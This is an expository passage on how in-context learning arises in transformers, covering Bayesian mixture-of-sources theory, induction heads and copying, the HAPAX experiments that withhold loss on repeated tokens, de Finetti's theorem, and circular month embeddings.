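To study mixtures of more sources, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from N coins, with heads probabilities evenly spaced between 0 and 1. As N grows, the best prediction approaches a simple rule that depends only on the counts:

P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Averaged over all the coins, the excess loss after ℓ flips is then about 1/(2ℓ) nats. To see why, we can treat the rule as an estimate of the coin's heads probability p, with an average squared error of about p(1 − p)/ℓ after ℓ flips. A small error δ in the probability adds about δ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats to the expected loss. When we substitute the average squared error for δ², p cancels and 1/(2ℓ) remains. Doubling the context therefore halves the excess, from about 0.01 nats after 50 flips to 0.005 after 100.

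This is a power law, and it requires many sources. With N equally likely coins, the excesses over all positions add up to at most log₂ N bits. The sum of 1/(2ℓ) grows without limit, so the excess for N coins must eventually fall faster than 1/(2ℓ). The transformers matched both predictions. On a fair coin, their excess fell exponentially at later positions after training on three coins, and much more slowly after training on many.

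The theory also predicts that the loss on a fair coin should rise at first. With very many coins, the expected loss is 1 bit before any flips, about 1.09 after one flip and 1.10 after two, before it starts to return to 1. The loss rises because the first flip, whether heads or tails, makes a biased coin seem more likely. Simplex, Riechers and Shai's research group, describes this rise for a network trained on 29 coins and reports that it is larger when the training data contain more coins. The rise does not contradict the theorem, because the floor is an average over all the sources in the training data and the loss on one of them can behave differently. It also shows that how well a model learns from a prompt depends partly on what else was in its training data.

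Language models also show power-law in-context loss. Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammars can produce a power law even in data from a single source, so the power law is not specific evidence for a mixture of sources. Natural text has nested grammar and comes from many sources, and Simplex says it is not yet known how the two effects combine.

### Mr. Wonka and Mr. Dursley

Some sources are much easier to tell apart than coins. In another experiment by Riechers and colleagues, half of the sequences come from a source about Mr. Wonka and half from one about Mr. Dursley. Both consist mostly of filler words, with an occasional "Mr." followed by the name. Before any name has appeared, the best prediction after "Mr." gives each name a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. After the first name, every later name can be predicted with certainty.

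A two-layer transformer learned this pattern. Its loss was high on the first occurrence of a name and dropped sharply after that. During training, the loss also showed the sudden transition that Olsson and colleagues associate with the formation of induction heads. These heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. Riechers and colleagues argue that they are useful because they help a model determine which source produced the text.

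They then trained a recurrent network on the same data. It showed a similar transition during training and reached nearly the same final loss as the transformer at every position. A recurrent network has no attention heads, so it must identify the source in some other way. This supports the claim that the fall in loss depends on the data and the training objective rather than on a particular mechanism.

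The experiment is weaker evidence about induction heads. Because only two names occur in the training data, a transformer could learn to treat "Wonka" as a sign of the first source without copying a name from the context. A test with a name that the network had never seen after "Mr." would show whether it copies names or only uses them to identify the source.

### The geometry of two sources

We cannot tell from a lower loss how a network keeps track of the source. Ray and colleagues examined this using two Mess3 processes with different parameters. Both emit the same three tokens, so no single token is enough to identify the active source. An observer has to infer both the source and its current state.

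The block-diagonal form determines how the two inferences combine. Multiplying by T(x) updates the states of each source as if the other did not exist, and the two affect each other only through the final division that makes the probabilities add up to one. The full belief is therefore a list of the beliefs about the states of each source, each multiplied by the probability of that source. Suppose the first source has probability 0.9 and its states have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the states of the second have (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The full belief is then

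(0.63, 0.18, 0.09, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03)

If we plot only the three numbers for one source, we get that source's fractal, scaled by its probability. As the evidence makes that source less probable, its fractal shrinks towards zero and the other source's fractal grows. Over many contexts, the plotted points fill a cone.

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 127 tokens and fitted a linear map from its activations to the full beliefs. On new sequences, the map reached an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network, and its plotted output showed the two cones. When the evidence clearly favoured one source, the activations varied along fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts.

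This experiment can show that a network represents more than next-token probabilities, which the original Mess3 experiment could not. The beliefs occupy five dimensions and the probabilities only two, so many different beliefs give the same probabilities. The network separates these beliefs even though its training loss measures only next-token prediction.

Ray and colleagues note that a network could store the same information in the same number of dimensions with a different geometry, by keeping the probability of the source separate and leaving the two fractals at full size. They found that the predicted geometry appeared most clearly when the network's initial weights were small. The evidence is a regression, and a single R² does not show how much of the fit comes from recovering the source and how much from recovering the states within it. It also does not show that the network uses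 the information.

Only one source is active at a time, so five sources with three states each have 15 states in total, whereas five parts of the same size running in parallel would have 243 joint states. Ray and colleagues expect a model of real text to contain many such groups of dimensions, most of them close to zero at any moment.

### What happens as training approaches the optimum

The theorem applies to models whose loss is close to the lowest possible. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies models before their loss gets that low. Its data resemble the coin example but have a larger vocabulary. Each of D topics is a random probability distribution over K tokens. Each document has one randomly chosen topic, and all its tokens are drawn independently from that topic's distribution.

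There are two good ways to predict such documents:

- The specialized predictor stores all D topics and uses the context to determine which one is active. This takes a number of tokens roughly proportional to log D, after which the excess loss falls exponentially.
- The general predictor estimates the topic from scratch by counting. It gives each token the probability (its count + 1)/(t + K) after t tokens, which for two tokens is the rule for many coins. Its excess loss is about (K − 1)/(2t) nats once the context is much longer than K tokens.

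The specialized predictor is best for topics in the training data, and the general predictor is best for new ones. In-context loss falls for both, so both learn in context by Riechers and colleagues' definition.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculated how much data a learner needs to find each predictor. The general predictor is a simple map from counts to probabilities with about K² parameters, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialized predictor has to store about D × K numbers, and the learner switches to it once the number of training tokens exceeds this. If there are enough topics, a learner should therefore find the general predictor first and the specialized one later.

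One-layer transformers behaved as predicted. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 512 topics, loss on training topics and new topics at first fell together as training data increased. After roughly the predicted point, loss on training topics kept falling towards its floor, while loss on new topics rose. With a vocabulary of 64, a network trained on 32 topics predicted new topics worse than uniform guessing, while one trained on 8,192 topics followed the general rule for both training and new topics.

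The theorem describes the optimum, but people usually want in-context learning to work on new sources, and in this model that ability peaks before the optimum and then declines. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the decline is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the size of the network or the length of training. Their result comes from one-layer networks and sources without internal structure. Applying the formula to natural text would also require counting its sources, but natural text does not divide neatly into a fixed number of them.

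### Prompts unlike the training data

Training loss depends little on how well a model predicts after prompts that are rare in the training data. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in a million training sequences, 10 extra bits of loss on each of them raise the average loss per sequence by only 0.00001 bits. Riechers and colleagues note that training loss places no constraint at all on predictions for prompts that never occur in training. The only limit is that a model's average loss on the new data cannot be lower than the entropy of that data.

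The GINC experiments by Xie and colleagues show how much this matters. In the results below, validation loss measures prediction error on new documents like those used in training, and few-shot accuracy is measured on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. The vocabulary has 50 tokens.

| Network | Validation loss | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
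| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM, a recurrent network, predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but was much more accurate on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because LSTMs resemble HMMs, which also update a state one token at a time. Two networks with almost the same loss can differ widely in few-shot accuracy, so low loss alone can't explain few-shot learning in this dataset.

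Xie and colleagues also tested a four-layer transformer on prompts from five concepts absent from the training data, and it failed. This fits the results of Cagnetta and Christensen, since a network trained on only five concepts would be expected to specialize in them. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts if it learned their parts separately, for example by combining a familiar subject with a familiar operation such as copying or reordering.

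### Explanation or restatement?

Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as a fall in loss as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues used a similar measure. They acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours of interest, but valued it because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defends this broad use of the term and treats few-shot learning as one part of a much wider range of abilities. On this view, any sequence task in which context substantially lowers the loss produces a kind of in-context learning.

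With this definition, the theorem nearly restates what it is meant to explain. A model that predicts as well as possible must make the best possible use of context, so its loss falls whenever context helps. Riechers and colleagues point out that the result follows from the loss alone, without any assumption about belief states. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that a network represents the hidden structure of its data, which has to be shown separately by experiments on activations.

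The theory makes specific predictions from the data alone. It gives the loss at every position, including the 1/(2ℓ) law and the initial rise on a fair coin, which the general claim that models learn from context does not imply. It also identifies data on which no in-context learning should occur, such as flips of a single coin. Since the argument does not depend on language or transformers, the theory predicts in-context learning on other kinds of data and in other architectures. The recurrent network in the Wonka experiment is one example. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors Are In-Context Learners* examines another, Evo2, a large model trained mainly to predict the next base in DNA sequences.

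The theory does not explain why training finds a near-optimal predictor, how the network performs the inference, or what happens with unfamiliar prompts. Riechers and colleagues call in-context learning "a mathematically inevitable consequence" of minimizing next-token loss, but they limit the proof to data like those used in training and leave a full account of other cases to future work. Simplex extends the idea to few-shot prompts by treating each type of task as a source, so that a few examples help the model identify the task. This covers tasks that resemble something in the training data. Simplex expects behaviour outside the training distribution to depend on the architecture as well as the data, which is consistent with the difference between LSTMs and transformers on GINC.

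## Repetition in the data and the copying it teaches

A good predictor has to use its context, but the theory doesn't specify how a network does so. In text, one of the simplest ways is to copy. If a page has already mentioned "the Dursleys", then "Durs" later on the page will probably continue with "leys". In the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of tokens complete a pair of neighbouring tokens that has already occurred in the same context.

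Repetition takes several forms, and they may teach a network different things:

- In exact repetition, the same string occurs again, as in "the Dursleys".
- In template repetition, a pattern occurs again with different words, as in "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". A few-shot prompt is an extreme case, since every example follows the same template.
- In nested repetition, repeated strings form larger patterns that also repeat, as lines recur within a chorus and the chorus recurs within a song.

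### How a transformer copies

Suppose a transformer has read "red fox saw red" and must predict the next token. It can copy "fox" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The position of "fox" now records that "red" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "red" searches for positions that record "red" as the previous token. It finds "fox".
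3. The induction head copies information about "fox" to the current position, which raises the probability of "fox" as the next token.

A standard transformer needs two attention layers for this, because the match in Step 2 uses information from Step 1. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is useful even for names that are specific to one document.

To find induction heads, researchers give a network a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of common phrases is no help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it also raises the probability of the token it attends to.

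### The first evidence

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, and tracked this difference during training. In models with more than one layer, it was below 0.15 nats until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed over the same period. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training and varied little between models of different sizes.

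In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the "leys" in "Dursleys" when the word had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which normally show little of it, and earlier in deeper models. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They proposed that similar heads, which match related tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They pointed out that networks might learn to combine heads across layers for the first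 time during this period of training, which could make several other mechanisms possible at the same time.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied what kind of data leads to in-context learning. They trained networks on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each character had the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or look them up in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. The test used characters that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random in each sequence, so memorized labels did not help.

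Transformers passed this test only if the training data contained both bursts and many rare characters. Bursts make the context useful, and rare characters are hard to memorize. When all characters were equally common, networks that were better at using the context were worse at memorizing characters. A single network did both when the frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. Even then, the network memorized only the common characters.

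Recurrent networks of the same size failed Chan and colleagues' test, although a recurrent network did about as well as a transformer in the earlier experiment with Mr. Wonka and Mr. Dursley. The likely reason is that the earlier experiment required only a choice between two familiar sources. Chan and colleagues' test required the network to retrieve an arbitrary label for an unfamiliar image, which is easier with attention.

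### Templates with different words

Few-shot prompts rarely repeat whole strings, so *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looks for a looser kind of repetition in ordinary text. It defines a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context that follow the same distribution. For example, "among Palestine" and "in Gaza" are both prepositional phrases that name a place in the same region.

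To detect these pairs, they used the idea that practice on one phrase should help with the other. They trained a language model for one step on the last token of the earlier phrase, then measured how much this changed its prediction of the last token of the later phrase:

strength = log p(later token) after the step − log p(later token) before it

To save computation, the researchers trained on earlier phrases in batches. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy on nine simple language and symbol tasks was 51% lower than after continued training on unaltered text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 2%.

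The drop persisted when Chen and colleagues excluded repeated strings, so exact copying cannot account for all of it. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, which might help explain why models can use examples from far back in a prompt.

The models could already learn from context before the experiment began. The random tokens removed a source of practice, but they also taught the models that a continuation suggested by earlier text was likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues chose this method so that the models would unlearn what they knew. The experiment therefore shows that training against parallel structures damages few-shot learning, but it does not show that parallel structures created it.

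### Which repetition produces induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, investigated which properties of text make induction heads form, and when. They distinguished two properties of repeated token pairs:

- Frequency is how often a token that already has a successor in the context occurs again.
- Reliability is how often the same successor then follows.

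In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, each new "Mrs" adds to the frequency, but "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley" lowers the reliability.

They trained 60 two-layer transformers on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus, with frequency and reliability set to chosen values. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough, and reliability mattered more. The heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values reversed, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a network that copies at a reliability of 0.1 is wrong nine times out of ten.

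The boundary roughly follows the formula

reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

where "needed" means enough for the best head to reach a prefix-matching score of about 0.5. The required reliability is about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9, 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

In a further experiment with fully synthetic text, repetition alone was not enough for a head to reach a high prefix-matching score. None did when the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed some copying in these networks. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the text also had Zipfian word frequencies and groups of words with similar successors, as natural language does.

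The time at which heads form in natural text depends mostly on how much text the network sees in each update of its weights. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula

updates until heads form = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. It gives, for example:

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Updates until heads form | Total tokens seen |
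|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

When each update uses more tokens, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens in total. This may be why earlier estimates of the tokens required ranged from tens of millions to billions. Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

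When Aoyama and colleagues changed only the share of sequences with repeated pairs, heads formed at about the same time but became stronger with more repetition. No heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because these contain too few repeats.

### Why the circuit takes time to form

An induction head is useful only when all its parts work together, so it is not obvious how gradual training can build one. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied this in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each input contains N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the network has to produce that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors every time, so the network can't solve the task by memorizing pairs.

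Muşat and colleagues proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the network in only 19 independent ways, however large it is. In their experiments, the final circuit used only three of these, one for each step of copying. When they restricted training to these three, the circuit formed slightly faster.

The three steps developed in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them:

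1. The output layer learns first. Before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the context. This average contains the right label, diluted among N pairs, so passing it on lowers the loss a little. This takes time proportional to N.
2. The induction head then learns to match items. The untrained first layer already gives each label a faint trace of its item, since the item comes just before it. Both this trace and the label's share of the output shrink as N grows, so the learning signal is proportional to 1/N² and this stage takes time proportional to N².
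3. The previous-token head learns last and quickly, because the rest of the circuit can now use what it provides.

The total time therefore grows with the square of the number of pairs, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The proof also assumes, among other things, that only the three quantities can change and that the question is always about the last pair. Simulations matched the predicted growth.

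This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads formed in fewer updates when sequences were longer. The results probably differ because the additional pairs in Muşat and colleagues' task are distractors, since the loss covers only the final answer. In ordinary next-token training, a longer sequence also adds more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for why longer contexts delayed learning of a recall task in another study. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might speed up learning by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the effective context.

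### Patterns within patterns

The basic copying rule fails when a token has had more than one successor. Suppose a sequence consists of the blocks abc, bca and cba in random order:

a b c c b a b c a c b

The next token should be a, because the last two tokens begin the block cba. But c has followed b twice and a only once, so a head that attends equally to all earlier successors of b would favour c. The head has to identify the current block to predict correctly.

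Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested pretrained models on such sequences, built from random tokens. They also used sequences with another level of structure, in which the order of the blocks followed repeating patterns. The three Qwen2.5 models they tested, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds from context.

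Some induction heads in early layers attended to earlier successors regardless of the block. Others, in later layers, increasingly attended to successors from the correct block as the sequence went on. When Saanum and colleagues removed all induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The later heads depend on context-matching heads, which carry information forward from preceding tokens. A linear probe on the output of some of these heads predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the current block was the same as the one before it. The circuit uses this information. When one such head was removed from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, but it almost stopped distinguishing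 between blocks.

The circuit also works on ordinary sentences. In one test, the prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends with "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". An induction head that had adapted to the blocks attended more to "Antonio", while a head that hadn't adapted split its attention about equally between "Antonio" and "Francisco". The same difference appeared across 32 test prompts.

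In these experiments, copying depends on inferring a hidden state, the block that is currently producing the tokens, so it is closer to belief updating than the basic rule suggests. But the nesting has a fixed depth, unlike in the grammars where units can contain others of their own kind. Saanum and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their results do not show which repetition in ordinary text teaches models to copy this way. They doubt that matching contexts would be enough for tasks that require abstract relations between tokens.

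### Training without a reward for copying

The evidence linking induction heads to few-shot learning was largely that they appear together. Şahin and colleagues tested the link by changing training. They first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalized the heads' attention pattern, a network learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions instead. When they reset the weights of induction heads as they formed, a small network produced three times as many as usual. Training seems to produce some mechanism for copying as long as copying lowers the loss.

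They therefore removed the reward with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on every token that completes a pair already seen in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared before, the network gets no credit for predicting "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". If another word follows, the loss counts as usual.

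Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. When they tested copying on repeated random sequences, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

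HAPAX also reduces the amount of training, since it ignores 31.7% of the tokens. A third model, trained as a control, ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. When the researchers stopped this run after 5,000 steps, the model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. HAPAX therefore reduces copying because of which tokens it ignores, not how many.

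The main test was on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, where copying should not help. In practice, some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples anyway. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested each task a second time with the right answer kept out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
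|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and counting (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did about as well overall as the other model in the standard test, and better when the right answer was kept out. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. Accuracy on most tasks was higher with five examples than with one, so the models were learning from the examples and not just relying on stored knowledge.

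The exceptions are the three sentence-level tasks, which ask for the sentiment of a sentence, the topic of a news item or the answer to a common-sense question. In the standard test, the HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on all three. On sentiment, it scored 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%. Without these tasks, the HAPAX model would have been slightly ahead overall, at about 20.4% to 18.8%. The ordinary model's advantage on them disappeared when the right answer was left out of the examples, which suggests that the advantage depended heavily on copying labels.

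The second test may exaggerate the HAPAX model's ability, however, because the right answer is never among the examples, which favors a model that avoids repetition. HAPAX training can teach a model to do this. Repeated pairs don't count towards the loss, so in every case that does count, the token that followed last time is wrong. There are signs that the model learned to avoid repeating pairs. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

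The word-form and translation tasks provide cleaner evidence, because keeping the answer out made almost no difference to either model. HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on both groups. For example, it put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Accuracy on translation was very low, however.

The main comparison used one random seed. Şahin and colleagues trained both kinds of model with two more seeds, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, and saw the same general pattern. The pattern also held for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% in the standard test against the other model's 23.0%, and 30.3% against 18.4% when the answer was kept out.

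Some copying survived in these experiments, so they do not show that few-shot learning can work without it. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This version cut copying accuracy by 89%, but its accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model. It ignored 52.5% of all tokens, many of them useful for other reasons. There was no control that ignored as many tokens chosen at random, so the drop in abstractive accuracy could come from the loss of copying or from the loss of other training.

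### What copying accounts for

The HAPAX models also clarify what the token-loss difference measures. In the ordinary model, it jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX model it got worse, and in the runs with additional seeds it became negative, meaning the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This is consistent with the theorem that loss should fall with context, because HAPAX does not train a model to predict every token.

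Şahin and colleagues then calculated the measure using only positions where copying could not give the right token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly. Most of the usual measure therefore reflects copying, which requires no knowledge of the process that produced the text. Copying may still help a network identify the source of a text, but the measure cannot distinguish this from plain repetition.

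Copying also matters for few-shot tasks in which the examples contain the possible answers. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of strings with a pattern, such as XHXH, and without one, such as ZEWF. The labels were the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar". Removing the three attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, out of 1,024, lowered the share of patterned strings the model labelled correctly by about 75 percentage points.

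But the model labelled more of the unpatterned strings correctly, so part of the change was a shift towards one label rather than a general loss of ability. Doan and colleagues also found that induction heads do not work alone. When they switched off up to 250 neurons in the last fifth of the layers, chosen because they are especially active when the model repeats itself, the same score fell by up to 60 points.

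Abstractive tasks seem to depend more on function-vector heads, which encode the task itself. These heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and removing them reduced its accuracy on these tasks. Function-vector heads may be related to induction heads in ordinary training, since Yin and Steinhardt found signs that some heads begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads. But the HAPAX results make it unlikely that the sudden appearance of strong induction heads is a necessary first stage.

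Template repetition could provide the training that abstractive tasks need. HAPAX ignores a token only if the same pair has occurred before, so most templates repeated with different words still count toward the loss. This explanation would reconcile the HAPAX results with those of Chen and colleagues, since models would learn to copy from exact repetition and to continue a pattern with new content from parallel structures. A direct test would be to train a model from scratch with the loss removed on parallel structures, as HAPAX does for exact repetition.

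## Symmetry in the data: order, position and the naming of tokens

A few-shot prompt repeats a template with different words, and the order of its examples usually doesn't matter. Both are signs of symmetry in the data. A symmetry of a process is a change to sequences that leaves their probabilities the same. The best predictor must share every symmetry of its data, because its predictions are ratios of sequence probabilities. So we can use a symmetry to infer something about how a well-trained model must behave, even if we know little else about the process.

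Three changes matter here: rearranging the items in a sequence, shifting along a line or cycle, and consistently replacing tokens with other tokens.

### Order and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. Consider again the random choice between two coins with heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The sequences HHT, HTH and THH all have the same probability:

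1/2 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.08

However, the flips are not independent. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.34, not 0.25, because the first head is evidence for the coin that favours heads. As *Deep de Finetti* (2023) points out, independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items can be correlated.

De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent sources:

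P(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over sources θ of [P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)]

The average gives each source θ a weight equal to its prior probability, and there may be infinitely many sources. De Finetti proved the result for sequences of two symbols, and Hewitt and Savage extended it to much more general items.

To see why it holds, take N exchangeable coin flips and suppose we know that K of them are heads. Every arrangement is equally likely, so the first few flips are like tickets drawn without replacement from an urn with K heads tickets and N − K tails tickets. If 5 of 10 tickets are heads, drawing one heads ticket lowers the chance of drawing another from 0.5 to 0.44. With 500 heads among 1,000 tickets, the chance falls only to 0.4995. As N grows, the draws become independent, with a heads probability equal to the long-run share of heads. That share is the hidden source, and it can differ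 from one sequence to the next.

The theorem can fail for finite sequences, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines exchangeability for them separately. Drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball gives red-black or black-red with equal probability. The sequence is therefore exchangeable, but a mixture of i.i.d. sources would sometimes give the same colour twice.

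For infinite sequences, the best prediction is also an average over sources, weighted by their probabilities given the items so far. Predicting exchangeable data well is therefore equivalent to inferring the source. Xie and colleagues' formula for few-shot prompts has the same form, but they assumed a hidden concept. In de Finetti's theorem, the existence of a hidden source follows from the fact that order does not matter. The theorem doesn't require a predictor to represent the source explicitly. With many coins, for example, a network could predict well just by counting heads and flips, without assigning a probability to any particular coin.

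Text is not exchangeable word by word, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. But the items can be larger than words. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the theorem to few-shot tasks by assuming that the data within each task are exchangeable. This assumption is about the data. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer's own predictions only if they are exchangeable too. A perfect predictor of exchangeable data would meet this condition, but a real language model may not. Some tests of whether models follow Bayes' rule, such as the martingale test, rely on this condition.

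### Shifts and the circle of months

Stationary data have a shift symmetry, because their statistics are the same at every position. Language also has shift symmetries in word meanings. For example, March is related to April much as June is to July.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. They start with word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

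M(i, j) = log [P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j))]

This is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues assume that for two months it depends only on the interval between them. Writing c₁ for neighbouring months, c₂ for months two apart and so on, we get:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | … | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | … | c₁ |
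| Feb | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | … | c₂ |
| Mar | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ | … | c₃ |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors, the vectors it only rescales, are waves.

To show this, we number the months m from 0 to 11 and take a wave that completes k cycles a year, with the value cos(30°km) at month m. Multiplying the matrix by this wave means taking a weighted sum of its values for each month. The months d places before and d places after month m have the same weight, and their values add up to

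cos(30°k(m − d)) + cos(30°k(m + d)) = 2 cos(30°kd) × cos(30°km)

This is the wave's value at month m times a number that doesn't depend on m. The whole sum therefore rescales the wave by

λₖ = c₀ + 2[c₁ cos(30°k) + c₂ cos(60°k) + … + c₅ cos(150°k)] + c₆ cos(180°k)

The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue λₖ. Suppose, for example, that c₀ is 1 and the association halves with each additional month of distance:

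| Cycles per year, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λₖ | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Word-embedding models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The wave with k = 0 has the same value for every month, so it does not separate them. The cosine and sine waves with one cycle a year have the next largest eigenvalues. They give month m two coordinates proportional to cos(30°m) and sin(30°m), which places the twelve months at equal intervals on a circle. In this example, the circle accounts for about 44% of the variance between months, and faster waves each account for less. The symmetry makes the eigenvectors waves, but the one-cycle waves account for the most variance only because nearby months appear together more often than distant ones.

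Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in text-embedding models and in the activations of large language models. Historical years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve with ripples. The main directions for US states vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts when nearby places appear together more often than distant ones. The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a location from only a few of these directions.

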